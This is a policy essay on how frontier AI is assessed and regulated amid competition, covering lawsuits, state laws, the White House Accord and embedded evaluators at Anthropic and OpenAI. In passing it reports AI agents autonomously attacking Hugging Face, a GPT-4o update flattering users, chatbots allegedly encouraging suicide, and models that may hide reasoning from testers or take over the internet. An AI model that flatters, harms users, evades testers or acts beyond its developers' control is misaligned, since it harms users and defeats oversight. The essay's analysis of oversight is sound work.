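In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

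More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

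The Raine complaint connects these harms to the race, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google presented a rival product. A complaint is one side's account, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which voluntary assessment cannot.

Several American states have since passed rules. Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A similar law in California took effect in January 2026 and also requires chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take breaks. From July 2027, companies must report to California how often they refer users to crisis services. None of these laws requires a trial before release, and a count of referrals will not show whether the referrals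 helped.

### Waiting too long or releasing too early

Delay also harms people, though they seldom know it. A clinician at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) that without AI Consult, she would have missed a child's heart condition and the child "would have just gone home" instead of being referred.

The mammography trial gives a rough estimate of the effects of delaying AI in screening. Norway screens about 250,000 women a year. If the Swedish results applied there, a year without AI would mean about 350 fewer cancers found at screening and 230,000 more readings by radiologists. It would also mean about 50 more interval cancers, but the trial's margin of error runs from 150 more to 80 fewer. The savings in radiologists' time are therefore much more certain than the benefit to women's health. A health service with too few radiologists has a stronger reason to start using AI early than one with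 enough.

Withholding chatbots would also do harm, especially to people who cannot get a therapist. But a small fault in a product with 800 million weekly users can harm many people. If a new version raised the number of users with signs of suicidal planning by 5%, 60,000 more people would show those signs every week. A study of 1,000 people could not detect this increase, because it would include only one or two such users.

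Developers can run much larger studies than hospitals, because they can give a new version of a chatbot to a random fraction of their users. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's users, or eight million people, received the new version for a week. About 12,000 of them would normally show signs of suicidal planning, and a 5% rise would add 600. Chance alone would seldom make this group differ from another of the same size by more than about 300. The company could therefore detect the increase within a week, though it would still have to find out whether the conversations reflected real danger.

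Such tests help only if the company measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but small-scale tests suggested users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It withdrew the update within days. Competition makes this mistake more likely, because a company can lose customers if it releases the version that is better for them instead of the one they prefer.

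A company can usually undo an update to an AI model quickly, but it can't always undo the attachment users have formed to the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Hospitals could face a similar problem with mammography software. If a new version proves worse, they can return to having two radiologists read each mammogram only if they still employ enough radiologists.

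## What the race does to government rules

Companies have to satisfy a regulator before selling mammography software, but no American agency has to approve a frontier model. This is partly because many officials and investors fear that waiting for approval would let China catch up. They assume that rules slow American developers, that Chinese developers face no similar rules, and that the delay would lose the United States its lead.

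Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument before ChatGPT appeared. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," he said in an interview quoted in *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, repeated the argument in August 2026 in response to Dario Amodei's calls for regulation. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks compares an AI regulator to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China.

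### Washington tries to override the states

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the states have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed.

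President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he described a race with adversaries and argued that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's provisions and what followed. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March the White House (2026) asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

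None of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws and that the commission has none to override them. No court has settled the question. Colorado's legislators replaced their AI act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, so federal pressure may have worked there without a legal victory. However, local critics had wanted changes since 2024.

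Elsewhere, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite the threats, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed federal duties for AI developers in exchange for limits on state regulation. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their June 2026 draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models". It also included audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call (2026) that the draft did too little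 about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are also the main subjects of the state laws on frontier developers. In November Trahan proposed making the bill a federal minimum, which would preserve stricter state laws and override weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances there, but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

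### Three state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sets the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

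Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including models they have not released. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

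New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. They too must publish safety frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Most of it resembles the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers will also need an annual independent audit, which no state had required before.

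None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Their effect depends mostly on publicity and on what others do with the information. For example, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face cite the California act. They argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

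The laws also focus on catastrophes, so a developer can comply with all of them without studying how its models affect hiring, benefit claims or lonely users.

### Federal review in private

The Trump administration's own checks on frontier models depend on the companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary federal review of advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). By August the White House had finished the framework for these reviews but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

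In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for hacking ability could help both hackers and developers who want to game the test. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or ability that triggers a review. Developers would then know whether the review applied to them and their rivals.

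The administration accepts some kinds of intervention. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Kahn. Companies may find such sudden decisions harder to plan for than published rules.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord after discussing the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

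webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the main terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
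3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord originally had no timetable. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026):

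| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety monitoring team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

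The auditors have no deadline for finishing. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about five major models between the signing and the deadline for hiring an auditor.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so a developer could pass with weak controls that work as designed. The accord doesn't require the auditor to publish anything, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. In Gan's model of the race, if audits aren't combined with a speed limit, developers respond to them by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

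Breaking the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. According to company emails, executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the harm.

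The accord leaves out effects on society. In 2023, seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made promises to the previous administration that were also voluntary but included prioritising research on risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, according to DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises its current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies accept in the text that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress did so, it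 could add a common standard for the auditors to apply and a penalty for failing it, both of which the accord lacks.

### China has rules of its own

Schmidt's picture of an unregulated China was wrong even before ChatGPT. In 2021 the Chinese government tightened its control of technology companies so sharply that they lost about $1 trillion in market value, according to *Regulate or Compete?*. In 2022 the government began requiring security assessments of algorithms that recommend content.

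China's main rules for chatbots have applied since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. It is responsible for the legality of its training data and for the service's output, which must respect "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard for testing this, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

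The Chinese government also promotes the industry it regulates. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improve the monitoring of AI's risks. The 2023 rules exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so developers can experiment freely until they launch.

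Chinese companies therefore face a check before launch that American companies do not. They still released at least 28 flagship models between January and 22 September 2026, so a check before launch, such as registration, need not halt an industry.

However, China's checks are weak evidence of how burdensome testing for catastrophic risks would be. They mainly concern content the government dislikes, and training a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects is easier than proving that an AI agent will stay under control. Sacks is right that China has not adopted the constraints Amodei proposes. If it never does, American developers would bear a burden that their rivals avoid, and the size of that burden would matter.

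### How much of the lead a rule would use up

Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a regulator spends one month reviewing each American model before release. Every model then reaches customers a month late, and the lead in released models falls to five months. The lead then stays at five months, because the developer can train each new model while the previous one is under review.

A rule that slows the research itself would reduce the American lead more. If American progress became 10% slower while Chinese progress continued at its old pace, a six-month lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear after five years. The effect of a rule on the lead therefore depends on whether it causes a fixed delay or a lower speed. A release delay can turn into a lower speed if the company needs the income or users' reactions to build its next model. But the delay also makes rivals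 wait longer for outputs they could copy.

The queues Sacks warns of are a realistic danger, but their length depends on staffing. OpenAI and Anthropic together release a major model every 18 days. If each review took 30 days, an average of 1.7 models would be under review at any time. One team of reviewers would fall further behind with each release, while two could roughly keep up. If Congress underfunded the regulator, it could damage the lead far more than one would expect from the law's text.

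SB 53 does not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model, and there has been no apparent slowdown since it took effect. In the law's first nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models about four times as often as in 2023. This is evidence against a large slowdown but does not rule out a small one, because AI was also speeding up its own development and the law covers all the leading American developers, leaving no unregulated group for comparison. The figures also do not show what a stricter law would do.

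No reliable figures yet exist for the cost of complying with the state laws, but both compliance and fines are likely to be small expenses for the largest developers. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026. Employing 50 people on compliance at $1 million each would cost the company less than 0.1% of that revenue, and a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes' revenue.

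A company with $500 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on the same 50 people. It would presumably hire fewer, but some of the work is the same whatever the company's size. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its proposed rules for AI used in sensitive decisions would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, or between 5% and 9% of the price in total. The Commission proposed the law itself, so its estimates may be too low.

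Weak rules can also harm the industry they govern. *Regulate or Compete?* notes that poorly enforced safety rules contributed to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and that public anger afterwards devastated Japan's nuclear industry. A milder version of this has already happened in AI. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, half as long as the month's review in the example above.

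### The example of aviation

Airliners became much safer and more fuel-efficient under strict regulation. Arnold Barnett and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that passengers' worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new jets in 2014 needed about 45% less fuel than new jets in 1968 to carry passengers the same distance.

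These figures show that innovation is possible under strict rules, but the industry might have advanced faster with fewer. Small private planes have changed much less. Cessna still sells a model that first flew in 1955, and a common explanation is that certifying a new design costs too much for such a small market. Amodei's proposal avoids some of this problem by covering only models above a computing power threshold.

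An AI regulator could not copy aviation's timetable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release 30 Opus models in five years. The regulator could adopt the principle that an independent body must approve a product before release, but it would have to decide within weeks. Tests for some dangers do not yet exist, so it would sometimes have to decide without good evidence, as developers do now.

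Aviation also shows how competition can weaken regulation. When Airbus began selling a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing hurried to update its 737. The FAA delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. A congressional investigation blamed both the pressure to compete with Airbus and the excessive delegation. Auditors chosen and paid by AI companies could come under similar pressure.

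Some rules push innovation in a useful direction. In the early 1970s, American card companies often made customers pay when thieves used their cards. A 1974 law limited what customers owed, which gave the companies a reason to prevent fraud. The software they developed to spot suspicious purchases was one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. A law that made AI developers pay for more of the harm they cause could likewise reward those who learned to prevent it.

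### Fifty states, small firms and early rules

Opponents of state regulation have a good argument that a single federal law would be simpler to follow than many state laws. Even the three frontier laws differ on when a developer must report an incident. A developer can satisfy both California and New York by reporting imminent dangers to life or health within 24 hours and everything else within 72, but this would not work if one state required a disclosure that another forbade, or if all fifty states defined an incident differently.

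The remedy is to pass a federal law. The executive order targets state laws with nothing to replace them, so it reduces complexity by reducing protection. Trahan's federal floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but stricter states would keep their own rules, and someone would have to decide which of two different laws was more protective. Duball notes that most state proposals concern chatbots and automated decisions. The patchwork of state laws therefore burdens a small company selling a hiring tool in twenty states more than it burdens a frontier developer.

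Lawmakers can exempt small developers from rules by setting thresholds, as California and New York have done. Amodei told critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. But a company just below a threshold has a reason to stay there, and a small company can build a dangerous model. Training costs fall over time, so a revenue threshold may exempt more dangerous models each year.

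The objection that rules come too early is harder to answer. Speaker Johnson said in September that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's proposals on AI, which were less than two years old. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by making each developer write and follow its own framework, so the details can change without a new law. But a developer can also write an undemanding framework, or weaken it when competition intensifies, though the law ensures that outsiders find out.

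Sacks's most serious charge is "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. He accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and so shut out start-ups and developers of open models. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. The comparison is imperfect because restaurants do not need billions of dollars of computing power or compete with rivals in China.

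Avoiding regulation does not prevent capture, though. One of the six companies drafted the White House Accord, and the six have agreed to meet regularly to update its safety standards. Start-ups had no vote on the text. A state legislature at least debates its bills in public, where smaller companies can object to a rule before it binds them.

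## Assessing while building

Officials who fear that rules will make their country lose its lead would prefer to assess AI without delaying developers. Several methods are meant to allow this. Developers can release a product in stages and monitor it afterwards, regulators can supervise trials, and outside evaluators can work inside the company while it builds. How much time these methods save, and who bears the risk, depends on which stages of development and release overlap with assessment.

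### An invented timetable

Suppose a company is developing an AI tool that advises hospitals on which emergency patients to treat first. In this example, whose figures are invented, building the tool takes six months and $20 million, safety tests take two months and $2 million, and a trial in a few hospitals takes six months and $8 million. Setting up computers and support staff for a national launch takes another six months and $60 million, of which the company could recover $20 million if it cancelled the launch.

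| | One step at a time | Set up during the trial | Release during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tool | Months 1–6 | Months 1–6 | Months 1–6 |
| Safety tests | Months 7–8 | Months 7–8 | Months 7–8 |
| Trial | Months 9–14 | Months 9–14 | Months 9–14 |
| Set up the national service | Months 15–20 | Months 9–14 | Months 3–8 |
| National launch | Month 21 | Month 15 | Month 9 |
| Money lost if the trial fails | $30 million | $70 million | $70 million |

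Setting up during the trial saves six months. If the tool earns $10 million a month, the earlier launch brings in an extra $60 million, while a failed trial costs an extra $40 million. If the probability of failure is p, the company gains on average when 60(1 − p) > 40p, or when p is below 60%. As in the slow version, only the patients in the trial face any danger.

Releasing the tool during the trial saves another six months, and unless patients sue, a failure costs the company no more than before. But hospitals across the country would then be using the tool before anyone knows whether it works. If it advises on 500,000 patients in those six months and harms one in 500, it will harm 1,000 people before the trial ends. A company that considers only its own finances has no reason to wait for the result before releasing.

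### Operation Warp Speed

The US government used the safer kind of assessing while building for covid-19 vaccines. Manufacturers normally wait for trial results before building production lines. Under Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the government paid them to build the lines and make doses during the trials. It backed several vaccines in case some failed, and committed about $18 billion in the program's first year.

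The government kept the large trials. Moderna's began on 27 July and enrolled about 30,000 people. The FDA wanted safety data on half the participants for at least two months after their last dose. It authorised the vaccine on 18 December, and the first doses left the warehouses that weekend.

Some of the bets failed. The government signed a contract worth up to $2.1 billion with Sanofi and GSK, whose vaccine produced a weak response in older people and never reached the American public. Poor quality control at a hurriedly expanded plant in Baltimore led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses, according to congressional investigators.

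Vaccine trials and the monitoring that followed them caught different problems, and even the large trials missed rare harms. About 22,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in its main trial. By 13 April 2021, after 6.8 million doses, doctors had reported six cases of an unusual and dangerous kind of blood clot. At that rate, the trial had about a 2% chance of including a single case. Health agencies paused the vaccine for ten days, then allowed it again with a warning.

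AI developers can copy only part of this. They already spend heavily on data centres before they know how well their next models will work, so they do not need public money to take financial risks. But while a stored vaccine affects nobody, a model awaiting release may already be in use inside the company, like one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

The pandemic also made the vaccine trials unusually quick. A vaccine trial ends once enough participants have caught the disease, and in late 2020 covid-19 was spreading fast. Building factories early would have saved much less time if the trials had needed three years.

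### Stages and supervised trials

A company that cannot learn enough from a trial can at least limit how many people use a new product at first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and the full one in November, watching for misuse in between. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview served a similar purpose.

A stage needs more users to detect rarer harms. If a fault harms one user in N, the chance of seeing at least one case among n users is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a stage with 1,000 users has only a 10% chance of revealing it, and a stage with 30,000 has a 95% chance. A stage should therefore include about three times N users to have a 95% chance of detecting the harm. It should also last long enough for slow harms to appear, since some, like the missed cancers in the mammography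 trial, take years. The first users should resemble the later ones, because a model tested by software companies may behave differently with lonely teenagers.

Monitoring after release extends the last stage indefinitely. It works best for models that run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can see how people use them and withdraw a faulty version. A developer can do neither after letting people download a model.

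In a supervised trial scheme, or regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try something the law would normally forbid. In January 2026, for example, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's decision each time. Doctors first had to check 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no errors in 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, so they would catch a bad system but might miss one that makes an error once in 200 renewals. More checks later would narrow the range of possible error rates.

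Utah has power over Doctronic because the company needs the state's permission to operate this way. A frontier developer in the United States needs no permission to release a model, so it gains little from a sandbox and can leave if the conditions become inconvenient.

### Waymo's cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows how a technology can be assessed while it is in use. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes crash data that other researchers can check.

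The data are much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. American roads average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about three people would die over the same distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Good average performance can also hide problems in unusual situations. In autumn 2026 several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important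 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Here the public could see the fault at once, the state had the power to act, and the company could remove the danger before repairing the fault by stopping one kind of trip, without closing its whole service. But a regulator also needs honest information. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco. When California suspended Cruise's permits, it accused the company of withholding video of the dragging.

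### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this information problem for frontier AI. Outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on whether a company monitors all its agents and how it reacts to an alarm, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

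On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

The first team, from METR, had started by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six people with company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під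 капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. It also published a review of Anthropic's August report that day, but that review assessed the risk as of 15 July. Evaluators inside a company can therefore report on more recent events.

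They can also correct what a company tells the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate only slightly under two and considered a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

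But competition limited what METR could show. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public can use evidence about how fast a company is improving its models to judge the danger, but rivals can use the same evidence to catch up. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

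### How far OpenAI followed

Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI on the same day as Amodei. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also links to statements from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the terms of two of these organisations with METR's at Anthropic.

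| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with redactions in set categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

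In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on every request for more access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, the ones many employees at the leading companies worry about most. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

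*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research's staff from publishing what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the staff can establish it independently. The staff can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

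On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent a firm conclusion. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible assessors, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example influenced a competitor, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" predicts, but OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise much sooner than it matched the access.

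### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce accepts free computing, equipment and a workspace from OpenAI, but no other compensation. METR relies mainly on donations. These arrangements protect independence, but donors may not be able to fund enough evaluators to cover every frontier developer.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could pay for far more people, but Accenture sells its clients services built on Claude. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and to have funding that continues when their findings are unflattering.

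Goodfire's position at OpenAI is even less independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may still make the models safer, but it does less to inform the public.

Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of evaluators.

### The comparison with banks

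Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the biggest national banks. The law entitles them to see the banks' records. Banks pay for the supervision through fees the agency sets, and they cannot dismiss an examiner. The agency can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, but it keeps most of its examiners' findings secret.

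METR can publish more than a bank examiner can, but it has none of these powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because it has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside.

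The criticism is fair about authority, and it supports Amodei's later proposal to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. But legal powers do not guarantee timely action. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but, by the Federal Reserve's own account, did not act forcefully enough before customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

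### When it is safe to release first

These cases suggest a rule for deciding when to release a product before its assessment is complete. Suppose that waiting would take T months and would reveal any serious fault. A sound product brings benefits worth b a month, and a faulty one does harm worth h a month. People need D months to notice the harm and A months to stop it, and L is the damage that stopping cannot undo. If the probability of a fault is p, releasing early is better on average when

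(1 − p)bT > p[h(D + A) + L]

If T is six months, b is $10 million, h is $20 million and p is 20% for the hospital tool, the left side is $48 million. If doctors notice the harm in one month and stop it in another, and it does no lasting damage, the right side is $8 million, so early release is worthwhile. If noticing and stopping take six months each, the right side is also $48 million and early release has no advantage. If the lasting damage amounts to $1 billion, the right side is above $200 million and the company should wait.

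Assessment during use works when harm shows quickly, people can reverse it, and someone is able and willing to act. Waymo's freeway rides largely met these conditions. Frontier AI meets them for only some harms.

Some faults in frontier models show within days. OpenAI noticed that a version of GPT-4o was flattering users and withdrew it in less than a week. The gap in young people's employment took years to build up, and a model that hides its reasoning from testers may show no fault at all until it does serious damage.

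A developer can reverse the release of a model that runs on its own computers, but not of one that people have downloaded. It also can't reverse the worst outcomes, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. These outcomes weigh heavily in the formula even when they are unlikely. If early release is worth $10 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 1% chance of disaster cancels the benefit.

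The ability to act is the condition governments could change most easily. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, the staff on call had the authority to stop the test but let it continue. Embedded evaluators can publish a warning, but the companies' leaders still decide how to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on those decisions.

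Releasing first is defensible for a chatbot's tone or a carefully monitored hiring tool that the employer can switch off, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help start a pandemic. The evaluators' announced tasks centre on misuse and on models that disobey their developers. Few outsiders yet have comparable access to study how chatbots affect jobs or mental health, although the developers' records could help with that research too.

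### Jumps in capability

Even an evaluator with full access may be too slow. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He worries that within six to twelve months of September, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Apollo Research's four-month pilot, announced in mid-November, would end in about mid-March 2027, six months after September. Its staff would still have to finish their reports and negotiate redactions after that.

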